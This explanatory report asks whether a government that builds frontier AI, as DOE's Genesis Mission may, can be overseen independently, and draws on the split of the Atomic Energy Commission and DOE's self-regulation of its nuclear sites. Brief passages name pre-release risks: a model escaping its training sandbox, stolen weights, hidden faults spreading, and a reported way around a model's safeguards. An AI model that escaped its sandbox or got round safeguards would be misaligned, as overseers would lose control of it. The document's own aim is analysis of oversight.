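# Governments regulating their own frontier AI development, and the precedent of the US Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

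## Governments as developers of frontier AI, and what oversight of them means

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build them. A government can also build one by training it in its own laboratories, paying a contractor to do so, or taking over a company that already builds such models. Most debate about regulation assumes that governments oversee private developers. When a government is the developer, the officials who want the model work for the same state, and possibly the same department, as the officials who have to judge whether it is safe.

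The United States has faced this problem before, in nuclear energy. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) built nuclear weapons and both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress broke it up in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) became the independent regulator of civilian reactors. The weapons complex and the national laboratories passed to what is now the Department of Energy (DOE), which still regulates most of its own nuclear sites. DOE also leads the Genesis Mission, the government's programme of AI for science. If a government trained a frontier model, would that model get weaker safety scrutiny than a company's, and how could anyone make the checks independent?

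### What a frontier training run is

A large language model is a very long calculation with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a short word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the errors. In post-training, the developer trains the model on worked examples from experts, then sets it tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, which is called reinforcement learning. A frontier training run produces one of the most capable models of its time.

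Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, so lawmakers count arithmetic instead. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, and a rule of thumb gives the rough total for pretraining:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of FLOP, N the number of parameters the model uses on each token, and D the number of tokens. Training a model that uses 70 billion parameters per token on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the frontier AI laws of California and New York cover models trained with more than 10^26.

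These thresholds are crude. Training methods improve, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year, and a small model can pick up skills with little compute by learning from the outputs of a large one. But a regulator who knows what hardware a developer has booked, and for how long, can estimate the total compute before the training run begins.

### Risks before release

Most product safety law takes effect around the point of sale, which can be too late for frontier models. A model writes and runs code during reinforcement learning, so a hole in its sandbox (the isolated computing environment meant to contain it) is a risk before training ends. A thief who stole a saved copy of the parameters could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Developers also use new models internally to work on their own software and on research into the next model, so a hidden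 fault can spread into systems that no outsider has examined.

A government might never release a model it trained for its own purposes, and a safety rule that applied only at sale or publication would not cover that model. Anthropic's model Mythos shows that a model can be put to significant use without a public launch. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 analysis, recounts how the company withheld Mythos from the public because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities, and gave it only to selected technology firms and organisations responsible for critical software. By early June, according to press reports, the National Security Agency was using it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

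### The forms state development can take

The Cairo Review places the seizure of a company, which is how people tend to picture nationalisation, at the far end of a range of government control. A government first demands to see what companies are doing, through reporting and testing. It may then require permission for certain training runs or deployments, and later draw the companies into classified work with priority access to chips and power. A takeover becomes a serious option only if these measures fail or a crisis comes. On this account, the United States is some way along the range but not close to formal nationalisation, while China has less need to own its companies because it has many other ways to steer them. This is one analyst's reading of a fast-moving year, but it rightly focuses on who holds the model, who decides on its release, and who may use it.

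State development proper comes in several forms, and they can overlap.

A national laboratory can train a model itself, with its own staff on a public machine. In the United States, those staff usually work for a contractor, because most DOE laboratories are government-owned but contractor-operated. The company UT-Battelle, for instance, manages Oak Ridge National Laboratory for DOE (OLCF, *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers*, 2025), so its employees would run the training there, on a machine that DOE controls.

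A government can also take a company's finished model and tune it on its own data, inside its own systems. This is cheaper by orders of magnitude, and governments already do it. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) describes a deal in which the start-up Reflection AI supplies DOE with open models that DOE can customise, and uses DOE's computing power in return. Tuning can add dangerous knowledge to a model or weaken the safeguards that the original developer tested, and that developer may never see the result.

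In a contractor-run public project, the state sets the purpose and supplies data or money, while a company trains the model. A nationalised company would keep its staff and machines but answer to the state as its owner. The most ambitious form is a single centralised project, in which a government brings together a country's leading researchers and computers, much as the Manhattan Project did for the atomic bomb. No government is publicly known to have started one for AI. Under the other forms, outsiders can compare a project's results with those of rival domestic developers, but a centralised project would leave no such rivals.

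### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025, with the aim of doubling the productivity of American science within a decade. DOE's Under Secretary for Science, Darío Gil, directs it. The order calls for a platform to "train scientific foundation models and create AI agents", with computers capable of large-scale model training, according to the passages that Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, quotes in published notes on the programme. (A foundation model is a broadly trained model that others adapt to particular tasks; an agent is a model that carries out multi-step work with software tools.)

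On the Genesis Mission's first anniversary, the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) listed 297 research projects at 369 institutions. It said that 20 federal agencies were participating and that the number of national science and technology challenges had grown from 26 to 33. It also reported that the first dedicated supercomputer was operating and that partners had provided $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing resources. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported in October that the partners include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. DOE therefore relies on some of the companies whose models the government may want to test or restrain.

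It is less clear how much public money supports the programme. Lockwood writes that Genesis launched without additional funding, and understands that the money for its $293 million research call of March 2026 was taken from the research budgets of other DOE offices. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Zhang (2026) writes that Gil has disputed reports that money was diverted in this way.

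The new supercomputer, Lux, is at Oak Ridge. According to the laboratory's computing facility, OLCF, it has more than 4,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training) and a peak speed of 20 exaFLOPS, or 2 × 10^19 operations per second, in the 8-bit arithmetic suited to training. AMD, which makes the chips, shares the cost. Genesis gets half of the machine's 3.5 million node-hours a year (a node is a unit of eight GPUs), and AMD and paying users get the rest.

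On those figures, Genesis's whole share of Lux for a year would provide about 10^26 FLOP if training ran at 40% of peak speed, which would be a good rate. That is enough for roughly one training run at the California threshold, provided Genesis used its share for nothing else. By most estimates, the leading companies were already passing that total in 2025.

The Department of Energy (DOE) is planning larger machines. Its March 2026 slides, *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!*, include two systems built with Oracle and Nvidia for Argonne National Laboratory, Equinox and Solstice. DOE announced Solstice in 2025 with 100,000 GPUs, some 25 times as many as Lux. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that runs the nuclear weapons programme, plans two more at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, which it described in July (NNSA, 2026). Myshatyn (2026), in *Genesis Mission*,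 put the total for DOE's supercomputers at over 4 zettaFLOPS in low-precision arithmetic. Lux supplies about a hundredth of that, so the total probably includes machines that DOE had planned but not yet switched on. Once Solstice is running, a shortage of hardware would no longer be a good reason to think that DOE could not train a frontier model.

However, the Department of Energy's April 2026 factsheet *Genesis Mission Models Team* describes a team that builds its agents on "the best frontier reasoning models from U.S. industry" and produces versions of frontier models tuned for DOE and NNSA. The models that the laboratories train themselves are specialised for fields such as materials, chemistry and biology.

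The nearest thing DOE has to its own general model is Genesis-Science-1 (GS1), a clear case of a contractor-run public project. According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research*, the start-up secures the computing power, trains the model and releases it, while DOE scientists supply data, define research tasks, design evaluations and validate the results. Arcee planned to release the "trillion-parameter-class" model before the end of 2026 with open weights, meaning that anyone can download its parameters.

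Despite its size, GS1 probably falls short of the frontier. Arcee's earlier model, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters, but its sparse design uses only a fraction of them on each token. By the formula above, a model trained on 20 trillion tokens would have to use more than 800 billion parameters on every token to reach 10^26 FLOP. If GS1 is also sparse, it will fall far short of that unless Arcee trains it on an extraordinary amount of text or uses a very large amount of compute for post-training.

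No government is publicly known to have trained a frontier model from scratch as of early December 2026. Some public bodies have trained smaller general models. Abu Dhabi's government-funded Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B in 2023, and two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in 2025. Both fall below 10^25 FLOP by the same formula. A classified training run is hard to rule out, but it would be odd for DOE to rely on industry's models if it had a comparable one.

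Within Genesis, the models team that builds the tools also writes the benchmarks that test each model's robustness and safety. The slides from March show that the consortium developing Genesis's models has teams for "Model Evaluation" and "Safety and Security" alongside one for "AI Self Improvement". For GS1, the Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* promises sandboxed tools, human approval of decisions that involve safety or security, and no blanket access to DOE systems. It adds that the "institution responsible for the work must still design and enforce those controls." This is self-regulation, in which the organisation that runs an activity also sets and enforces its safety rules. Few people would object to this for a model of magnets or power grids, but the case for stronger oversight grows with the model's capability.

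### Five tests of scrutiny

The alternative is outside regulation, in which a separate body can issue binding orders, refuse permission or impose penalties. Real arrangements often fall between the two, and a government can describe almost any of them as independent review. Five questions make the comparison more exact.

1. Who sets the rules? A developer can write its own standards, or a legislature or separate agency can write them. It matters too whether the developer can grant itself exceptions.
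2. Who can look? Useful access covers the model, the training records and the staff, and it begins before or during the run. For a secret project, reviewers also need security clearances, and someone in government decides who gets them.
3. Who can stop the work? An adviser can warn that a run is unsafe. A regulator can forbid it, or refuse to let it start until the developer presents an adequate safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.
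4. Who can punish? For a company the answer may include fines, prosecution and private lawsuits. A fine on a government department moves public money from one account to another, and often the law does not allow one at all.
5. What does the public learn? This includes the rules, the test results, the accidents and any disagreement between the reviewers and the developer.

An overseer can do well on one question and badly on another. For example, an inspector who works on site but has no power to give orders has excellent access but cannot stop anything.

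In 2026, the government had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model, after learning of a possible way around the safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. The Cairo Review finds that officials, intelligence agencies and cloud providers improvised the decision, with no settled rule on who had the authority to make it. Still, the pressure came from outside the developer, whereas if a federal laboratory had built the model, one part of the government would have had to stop another.

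State development can be more open than private development in some ways. Arcee and DOE have promised to publish GS1's weights and a technical report, which is more than the public gets for the leading companies' closed models. But in a February interview for FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026), Gil declined to say what Genesis was expected to cost. If NNSA tuned a model on weapons data, classification would probably keep even the test results secret.

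## How the Atomic Energy Commission came to be split

For its first eight years the AEC had no civilian nuclear industry to regulate. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a monopoly, with the AEC owning all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb or a reactor) and the plants that produced it. According to Mazuzan and Walker's *Controlling the Atom*, the fight over the bill was largely about whether civilians or the military would run the new agency. *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* (Buck, 1983) traces the idea of a single agency to an American plan for one world body to develop, produce and control atomic energy. The plan failed because the Soviet Union did not support it, but Congress used the same idea at home.

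The AEC continued the wartime practice of hiring contractors to do most of the work. In 1952 it had about 6,700 employees, while its contractors had about 135,000, according to *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992). General Electric ran the reactors at Hanford in Washington state that made plutonium for bombs. Outside experts could advise on safety there but not give orders. In 1950 the AEC's Reactor Safeguards Committee became alarmed that a Hanford reactor might run out of control more violently than anyone had imagined. Its members said that proof that the chance of disaster was only one in a million would settle their worries. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts that General Electric had too little operating experience and computing power to work out such a figure, and the reactors kept running.

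### Two duties in one agency

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the monopoly by allowing companies to own reactors under licence from the AEC. It also gave the agency a dual mandate, a legal duty both to encourage private nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards. The AEC continued to make weapons as well. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation*, calls these functions "in many respects inseparable and incompatible".

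Officials were in a hurry to develop nuclear power because they feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would get ahead, not because electricity was short. In 1953 an AEC commissioner, Thomas Murray, spoke of a "nuclear power race". The utilities were more cautious, because reactors were expensive and nobody expected quick profits. The AEC needed private firms to build reactors, so it had to be careful not to frighten them off with rules. Another commissioner, Willard Libby, warned in 1955 that nuclear power might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

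Licensing had two steps. A company first applied for a construction permit, which the AEC could grant on "reasonable assurance" that the plant would be safe, even if important questions were still open. Once the plant was built, the company needed a second licence to load fuel and start up. AEC staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, reviewed each application, but the five commissioners made the decision. The two-step process suited a technology that was changing quickly, but it also meant that the AEC might face the hardest questions only after the company had spent its money, when a refusal would have badly hurt the programme the AEC was trying to promote.

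The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house, alone oversaw the AEC in Congress. No other joint committee could recommend legislation, and Congress usually passed what this one put forward. The AEC had to keep the committee informed of all its activities. In the mid-1950s, the committee's Democratic majority mostly complained that the AEC was moving too slowly. In 1956 two of its members, Chet Holifield and Albert Gore, introduced a bill to make the agency build six pilot plants of different designs. Congress narrowly rejected the bill, but the commissioners were now under pressure from the committee to show results.

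The AEC spent far less on regulating nuclear power than on developing civilian reactors. In fiscal year 1969 it spent $9 million on regulation out of a combined $239 million for the two, or 3.8%. By 1974 it was spending $54 million out of $386 million, or 14%. Over those years the number of nuclear plants that utilities were running, building or planning rose from 104 to 247. These figures come from the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), a report on the bill to break up the AEC.

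By 1974 about 1,400 of the AEC's 7,439 employees worked in regulation. The AEC's contractors employed about 85,000 more people, and if they are included, regulation had about 1.5% of the workforce. Writing rules costs less than building reactors, so a small share does not prove neglect. But the committee compared the regulators' resources with those of the development side and called the regulatory division "weak and undernourished".

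### The conflict in practice

The first big test came in January 1956, when a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor on Lake Erie, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Fermi reactor was to be a fast breeder, a type that makes more plutonium than it uses, and engineers knew much less about it than about reactors cooled with ordinary water. The application was also the first under the AEC's own demonstration programme, which subsidised private reactors. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards told the commissioners in an internal report that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to assure them that the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. The committee also doubted that the missing information would be available in time for the company's schedule.

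The AEC granted the construction permit anyway. It argued that a permit to build was not a licence to operate, and that the company would have to answer the open questions before it could get the licence. The Joint Committee was furious at how the agency had handled the advisers' report, and in 1957 Congress gave the advisory committee a basis in law and required it to publish its reports on licence applications. The advisers had always had good access to the technical evidence, and the public could now read their conclusions, but the advisers still could not stop a project. Labour unions sued over the permit, and in 1961 the Supreme Court sided with the AEC. Part of the Fermi reactor's core melted in October 1966, without injuring anyone.

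A second dispute concerned what the AEC knew about the worst accidents. In 1957 Brookhaven, one of the agency's national laboratories, produced WASH-740 at the Joint Committee's request. WASH-740 estimated that if a reactor lost its coolant and both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed, the accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. The AEC, relying on a poll of experts, put the chance of such an accident at about one in a million per reactor each year, but admitted that nobody knew the true figure. Opponents of nuclear power quoted the study constantly.

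In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for an update. The results were worse, for the simple reason that reactors had grown and now held more radioactive material. The AEC then tried to put them in context by estimating the odds. A contractor, Planning Research Corporation, worked from the small amount of operating data available and concluded that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation. That may sound rare, but the industry was thinking about a future with 1,000 reactors, and at that limit:

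1,000 reactors × 1/500 accidents per reactor per year = 2 accidents a year

Another method gave odds between one in 100 million and one in 10,000 trillion per reactor per year. Regulatory staff judged the estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the update. It refused requests from antinuclear groups and later from Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska to see the update, though it promised Gravel a new study.

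The AEC had a defensible reason to withhold the probabilities, because the two estimates were too far apart to be very informative. That reason did not apply to the estimates of deaths and damage. Wellock describes refuting WASH-740 as a priority for the AEC, and an agency with no duty to promote reactors would have had less to lose by publishing a study with worse results. The regulators were also short of staff. In 1971 the AEC gave the promised replacement study to a few people in its regulatory office, with about $200,000, but they made no progress because they had dozens of licence applications to process. The AEC then brought in Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, whose study, WASH-1400, cost several million dollars and employed nearly 60 experts.

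The AEC also decided how much radiation a nuclear plant could release. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at the agency's Livermore laboratory, began to argue that the limits were at least ten times too high. They calculated that if the whole population received the permitted average dose of 170 millirem a year, thousands more Americans would die of cancer annually. The AEC answered that nuclear plants exposed the public to far less than that. This was true, but it also suggested that the industry could operate under a much lower limit. The danger of low doses was also still an open question at the time, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*.

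Without waiting for an answer, Minnesota tried to impose far stricter radiation limits than the AEC's on a plant at Monticello. The utility sued, and the federal courts ruled that only the AEC could regulate radiation hazards from nuclear plants. States therefore could not tighten limits set by an agency that also had a duty to promote reactors. The pressure had some effect. In 1970 President Nixon gave the new Environmental Protection Agency the power to set general radiation standards, and the next year the AEC proposed much lower design targets for reactors. In 1972 a National Academy of Sciences committee concluded that the old population limit was unnecessarily high.

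The courts were less helpful to the AEC on other environmental matters. The National Environmental Policy Act, which Nixon signed in January 1970, required federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC applied it narrowly. Its licensing boards, for example, had to consider effects other than radiation only if someone raised them. Opponents of a plant at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay, took the agency to court. In July 1971 a federal appeals court in Washington called the AEC's reading of the law "crabbed" and ordered it to consider a wider range of hazards. A new chairman, the economist James Schlesinger, took over that summer, and Nixon appointed other commissioners from outside the nuclear establishment. The AEC had to obey the court, and it quickly changed its practice.

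The last and most damaging dispute was about emergency core cooling, the system that floods a reactor with water if its normal coolant escapes. Until 1966 regulators had counted on the containment building to hold in the radioactivity even if the core melted. Then experts reviewing two large new reactors realised that a molten core might break through the building. An AEC task force backed the industry's proposal to make the emergency cooling so reliable that the core would never melt. The AEC shifted its research from molten cores to tests of the cooling systems. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, thought that research into extreme accidents was unnecessary because a major meltdown "would not be permitted to occur".

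In small-scale experiments in Idaho in late 1970 and early 1971, emergency cooling water failed to reach a model reactor core. The AEC issued temporary criteria and in January 1972 opened public hearings on permanent ones, which ran, with breaks, until July 1973. Opponents accused the agency of silencing a staff witness who disagreed with it, and engineers from its own laboratories testified about their doubts. The AEC tightened the criteria at the end of 1973, but by then many people saw it as a promoter of nuclear power that had lost interest in safety, and even members of the Joint Committee were talking about breaking it up.

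### Separation inside the agency

The AEC had already partly separated regulation from development in 1961, when it moved the regulatory staff from the general manager, who ran the development programmes, to a Director of Regulation who reported directly to the commissioners. This may have protected individual reviewers from colleagues who wanted a reactor approved. In October 1971 Schlesinger went further and told an industry audience that the AEC would no longer fight the industry's battles.

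Critics pointed out that the same five commissioners still directed both chains of command. The Senate Committee on Government Operations found that the commission devoted many times more money, staff and equipment to development than to regulation. In practice, the Director of Regulation supervised the regulators day to day while the commissioners spent their time on new technology.

The separation also left out research. All 54 people who managed reactor safety research worked on the development side, and their contractors mostly used AEC laboratories. The staff who licensed a reactor therefore depended on its promoters for much of the evidence about its safety. A government could easily repeat this mistake with AI. Its evaluation team would have limited independence, even with its own director, if the development team ran the only laboratory that could do the tests.

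The AEC was more defensible than its reputation suggests. Almost everyone who understood reactors in the 1950s worked for the agency or its contractors, so a separate regulator would have had trouble finding staff. The AEC also had a strong interest in safety, because one disaster could have destroyed the industry. And its regulatory staff challenged companies' claims. When General Electric claimed that the odds of a reactor failing to shut down in an emergency were less than one in 400 trillion, technical adviser Stephen Hanauer told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". But the staff had much less success in getting a decision, and according to Wellock the issue stayed unresolved for another 15 years.

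The need for expertise is a good argument for giving regulators access to the developer's people and laboratories, but a weaker one for making them work for the developer. When Congress split the AEC, it moved safety researchers to the new regulator and guaranteed them use of the government's test reactors.

### What the 1974 Act did

Safety was only one reason for the split. Nixon wanted to bring the government's scattered energy research into one agency, and the oil crisis of late 1973 made this urgent. In November he asked Congress to deal with the energy agencies separately from a larger and more controversial reorganisation, so that the law would pass sooner. Supporters of nuclear power also wanted an independent regulator, because approval from the AEC no longer reassured many people. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, supporters and critics agreed that the promotion and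 regulation of nuclear power should be separated.

The administration's first bill would have renamed the AEC's regulatory side but kept its organisation and the same five commissioners, all of them Republicans. The Senate committee insisted on new commissioners confirmed by the Senate, a balance between the parties, and a research office of the regulator's own.

President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The Act abolished the AEC and gave its licensing work to the NRC, a five-member commission with no more than three members from one party. The rest of the AEC's work went to the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which also took over research on coal, solar and geothermal energy from other agencies. The White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), the file that officials prepared for Ford's signature, put ERDA's budget for the year at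 $4.2 billion and the NRC's at about $140 million. Both agencies opened on 19 January 1975.

It is harder to say how much the split changed. Nearly all of the NRC's staff came from the AEC, and its first chairman, William Anders, had been an AEC commissioner. The Senate committee expected the regulators' operating budget to rise from $54 million to $125 million, but $53 million of that was for safety research, which the development side had managed until then. Excluding that research, the expected increase was about a third.

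In March 1979 about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The commission that investigated the accident for President Carter found that some of the AEC's promotional philosophy still influenced how the NRC regulated, even though the regulators had moved to a new agency.

Still, the NRC did some things that the AEC probably would not have done. In 1979 it publicly rejected parts of WASH-1400, a study that made nuclear power look safe but whose methods had drawn fierce criticism when it came out in 1975. The AEC had left its own awkward accident study unpublished. WASH-1400 later regained much of its standing, partly because it had identified weaknesses of the kind that led to Three Mile Island. The new arrangement was also politically fragile. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), the official history of the split, ends in the early 1980s, when both the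 NRC and DOE survived attempts to dismantle them. Congress had already abolished the Joint Committee in 1977.

Some admirers of the 1954 Act want to use it as a model for AI policy. In *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025), Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argue that the United States again faces a rival power and a disruptive technology. They believe the 1954 Act helped the country lead safely in both civilian and military uses of nuclear energy by opening the field to business under clear, central federal rules. They want AI policy to encourage commercial development in the same way.

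Nuclear power did grow under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and by 1974 the United States had 43 power reactors, which supplied 6% of its electricity. But the Act's single federal regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), also promoted nuclear power, and Congress abolished it in 1974 for that reason. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a single federal regulator too, so clear national rules don't require the same agency to promote the industry. The comparison with AI is also awkward where it appeals to a race with a rival, because the same fear made the AEC reluctant to regulate firmly in the 1950s. The Act is least useful as a precedent when the government is the developer, since its licensing system never covered the AEC's own reactors and weapons plants.

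### What Congress left out

The 1974 Act did little to change that. Congress separated the regulator from the promoter, but it mostly let the regulator keep the territory it already had. Section 202 of the Act made a short list of exceptions, which gave the NRC power to license these government facilities:

- demonstration breeder reactors that supply a utility or are meant to prove the design's commercial value;
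- other new demonstration reactors of the same kind;
- stores for high-level radioactive waste from licensed activities;
- new long-term stores for the government's own high-level waste, unless they are part of research and development.

The NRC did not control the rest of ERDA's nuclear facilities, which included the weapons plants, the reactors that made plutonium, the research and test reactors, and the waste tanks already in use. ERDA took over almost all of the AEC's technical facilities, which were worth $9.7 billion in 1974. DOE's chief historian, Eric Boyle, said that over two-thirds of the department's budget in recent years has gone to the legacy of nuclear weapons development, from maintaining the stockpile to cleaning up old sites (Department of Energy, 2025).

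The Senate Committee on Government Operations explained its exceptions mainly in commercial terms. It reasoned that if NRC staff could study a new type of reactor while the government was still demonstrating it, they would be ready to license companies' later versions more quickly. A research reactor that would never lead directly to a commercial plant fell outside the exceptions, however dangerous it might be. NRC researchers could visit ERDA's test reactors to learn from them, but the committee stressed that the NRC had no authority to regulate those reactors.

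The weapons programmes also required secrecy, but that can explain at most part of where Congress set the limits of the NRC's control. The committee wanted the programmes to continue much as before, "under the same conditions of security". It was unsure whether they belonged in ERDA, and asked for a one-year study of whether to move them to the Department of Defense. But Brookhaven worked only on peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and its research reactors stayed outside the NRC's control as well. A simpler and better explanation is that Congress was answering complaints about commercial nuclear power, where there were utilities to license, neighbours who objected and a court ruling to obey. The government's own sites had caused less public argument, partly because the public knew less about them.

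The committee noted in its report that waste was leaking from temporary tanks at AEC sites, and that most of it came from the weapons programmes. Even so, the bill left existing tanks with ERDA and applied NRC licensing only to new long-term stores.

To cover the gap, the committee relied on ERDA's own Assistant Administrator for Environment and Safety to inspect and audit the whole agency, a job it called "especially imperative" where the NRC had no authority. The duties included checking for leaks of radioactive waste and guarding weapons material against theft. But the Assistant Administrator answered to the head of ERDA, who was also responsible for developing reactors and building nuclear weapons. The 1974 Act therefore left one agency in charge of both nuclear development and safety at most government sites, an arrangement it had ended for private power plants. DOE took over those sites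 in October 1977 and continued to regulate them itself.

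## How the Department of Energy regulates its own nuclear sites

DOE owns its nuclear sites but pays companies and universities to run most of them, so it regulates mainly through contracts. Its officials write a safety requirement, add it to a contract, approve the contractor's plan for meeting it and inspect the work. If the contractor falls short, they can cut its pay or fine it. At almost every step, these officials answer to someone whose main job is to deliver weapons, research or, since 2025, new reactors.

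### From an order to a fine

DOE has issued some of its safety rules as federal regulations, which it can change only after publishing a proposal and taking public comments. Much of the detail is in DOE orders, which are internal directives on matters such as reactor safety systems, site security and accident investigations. DOE can legally change an order without public comment, according to *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (Brumfiel, 2026), an investigation for the US broadcaster NPR.

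An order binds a contractor once DOE has written it into the contract. The Department of Energy's *NE O 425.1* (2025), an order on starting up nuclear facilities, is typical in requiring officials to put its list of contractor duties into every contract that involves such facilities. Each contract has its own list of the orders that apply. The Department of Energy's *List of Applicable DOE Directives* for Idaho National Laboratory, the main site for testing reactors, belongs to a contract that had been modified 641 times. DOE's standard terms let the official in charge of a contract add or remove an order without the contractor's consent, after hearing what the change would cost. DOE can therefore tighten or relax the rules at a site quickly.

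The contractor also has to show that its plans are safe. The federal regulation 10 CFR 830 requires the operator of a hazardous nuclear facility to write a documented safety analysis, a safety case that covers the possible accidents and the equipment and procedures meant to prevent them. Once DOE approves the analysis, a readiness review checks whether the plant and its staff match it. In October 2026, for example, Last Energy won approval of the safety analysis for a small reactor in Texas, which left only the readiness review before DOE could authorise the reactor to start, according to World Nuclear News' *Last Energy's Texas micro-modular reactor clears safety analysis* (2026).

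The official who approves a facility's safety analysis normally works for the programme that wants the facility, or for its field office. That official may know the facility very well and has strong reason to want to avoid an accident there. But refusing approval delays the programme, and the official's own superiors then have to explain the delay.

Other regulations protect workers. 10 CFR 835 limits a worker's radiation dose to 5 rem a year, the same limit the NRC applies at civilian plants. 10 CFR 851 covers ordinary industrial hazards such as falls and welding fumes.

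DOE's field offices keep inspectors on site, who see the work every day but report to a manager with production goals to meet. Headquarters has had a separate inspection office outside the production programmes since 2014. Its staff are more independent, but they visit less often and still answer to the Secretary of Energy. Inspection also depends on DOE's own staffing. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that staff cuts had reduced oversight of the security of nuclear material, and that NNSA had lost more people than it had recently gained (reported in Newhouse, 2026, *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*).

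The quickest way for DOE to penalize a contractor for poor performance is to cut its fee. DOE's standard contract clause sorts safety failures into three degrees. The least serious can cost a contractor up to 10% of its fee, the middle group 11% to 25%, and the worst 26% to 100%. A contractor that had earned a $40 million fee would normally lose at least $10.4 million for a failure of the worst degree. This gives contractors an incentive to operate safely, but the fee also rewards them for meeting production and research targets, and DOE decides how much weight each gets.

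In 1988, Congress gave DOE the power to fine its contractors in return for renewing their protection under the Price-Anderson Act. The 1957 act limits what nuclear operators have to pay after an accident, and the government pays on behalf of DOE's contractors. The fines were initially capped at $100,000 a day for each violation of DOE's nuclear safety rules, and the limit has since risen with inflation. Contractors' staff can also face prosecution for deliberate violations. Under 10 CFR 820, DOE investigates, issues a notice of violation and proposes a fine, which the contractor can contest. Congress added fines for breaches of ordinary worker safety rules in 2002.

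The 1988 law exempted the organisations that ran several national laboratories, including Argonne, Los Alamos and Brookhaven, from fines. Congress ended that exemption in 2005 for later contracts, but capped a non-profit contractor's annual fines at the fee it earned under the contract. The cap applies to UT-Battelle, the non-profit that runs Oak Ridge and its supercomputers.

DOE cannot fine itself. If it gives a contractor too little money or time to do a job safely, the contractor pays any fine, not the officials who set the schedule. At weapons sites, the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, who is responsible for producing the weapons, also signs the penalty notices.

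### What came to light in the 1980s

DOE had none of these powers to fine when the public learned how badly it and the AEC had contaminated their own sites.

In February 1986, after pressure from residents and journalists, DOE released 19,000 pages of old documents about Hanford. They showed that the plant had released large amounts of radioactive iodine into the air in the 1940s. In one secret experiment in December 1949, the operators deliberately released about 8,000 curies of it, compared with about 15 curies in the Three Mile Island accident. Hanford also had 177 underground tanks of liquid waste, dozens of which had probably leaked a total of about a million gallons.

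At Fernald, a uranium plant in Ohio, a faulty dust collector released nearly 300 pounds of enriched uranium oxide in late 1984. Neighbours then learned that tests in 1981 had shown uranium in three wells outside the site. They sued the contractor, National Lead of Ohio, which argued that it had followed the government's instructions. In 1989 the government agreed to pay $78 million.

Savannah River in South Carolina made plutonium and tritium for weapons. In 1988, a congressional hearing revealed an internal memo from the site's contractor, DuPont, that listed 30 serious reactor incidents since 1957, none of which the public had heard about. DuPont maintained that it had told government officials at the site. If so, the local office knew about the incidents and did little to inform others. DOE shut down the site's last operating reactors that year over safety problems.

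Rocky Flats, near Denver, made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. In June 1989 agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant, a highly unusual action by one part of the government against another. The contractor, Rockwell, pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. GAO concluded in 1989 that the bonuses DOE had been paying Rockwell did not adequately reflect the plant's environmental and safety problems.

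Much of this contamination dates from the 1940s and 1950s, when private companies also dumped dangerous waste with little thought. But the leaks at Fernald and the crimes at Rocky Flats happened while DOE was in charge. A National Research Council committee reported in 1987 that DOE relied almost entirely on its contractors to identify safety problems at the weapons reactors, because its own staff knew much less about the reactors. DOE had authority over its contractors, but it often lacked the expertise to question them, and pressure for production gave it little reason to try.

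In 1988 GAO estimated that fixing the weapons complex's problems would cost more than $100 billion. By 2019 DOE put the cost of the remaining cleanup at more than $500 billion in its accounts, and that figure rose over the next few years even though DOE was spending about $7 billion a year on the work. The increase largely reflects better knowledge of how difficult the waste is to treat, particularly in Hanford's tanks. Self-regulation had allowed the AEC and DOE to leave most of the cost to later governments.

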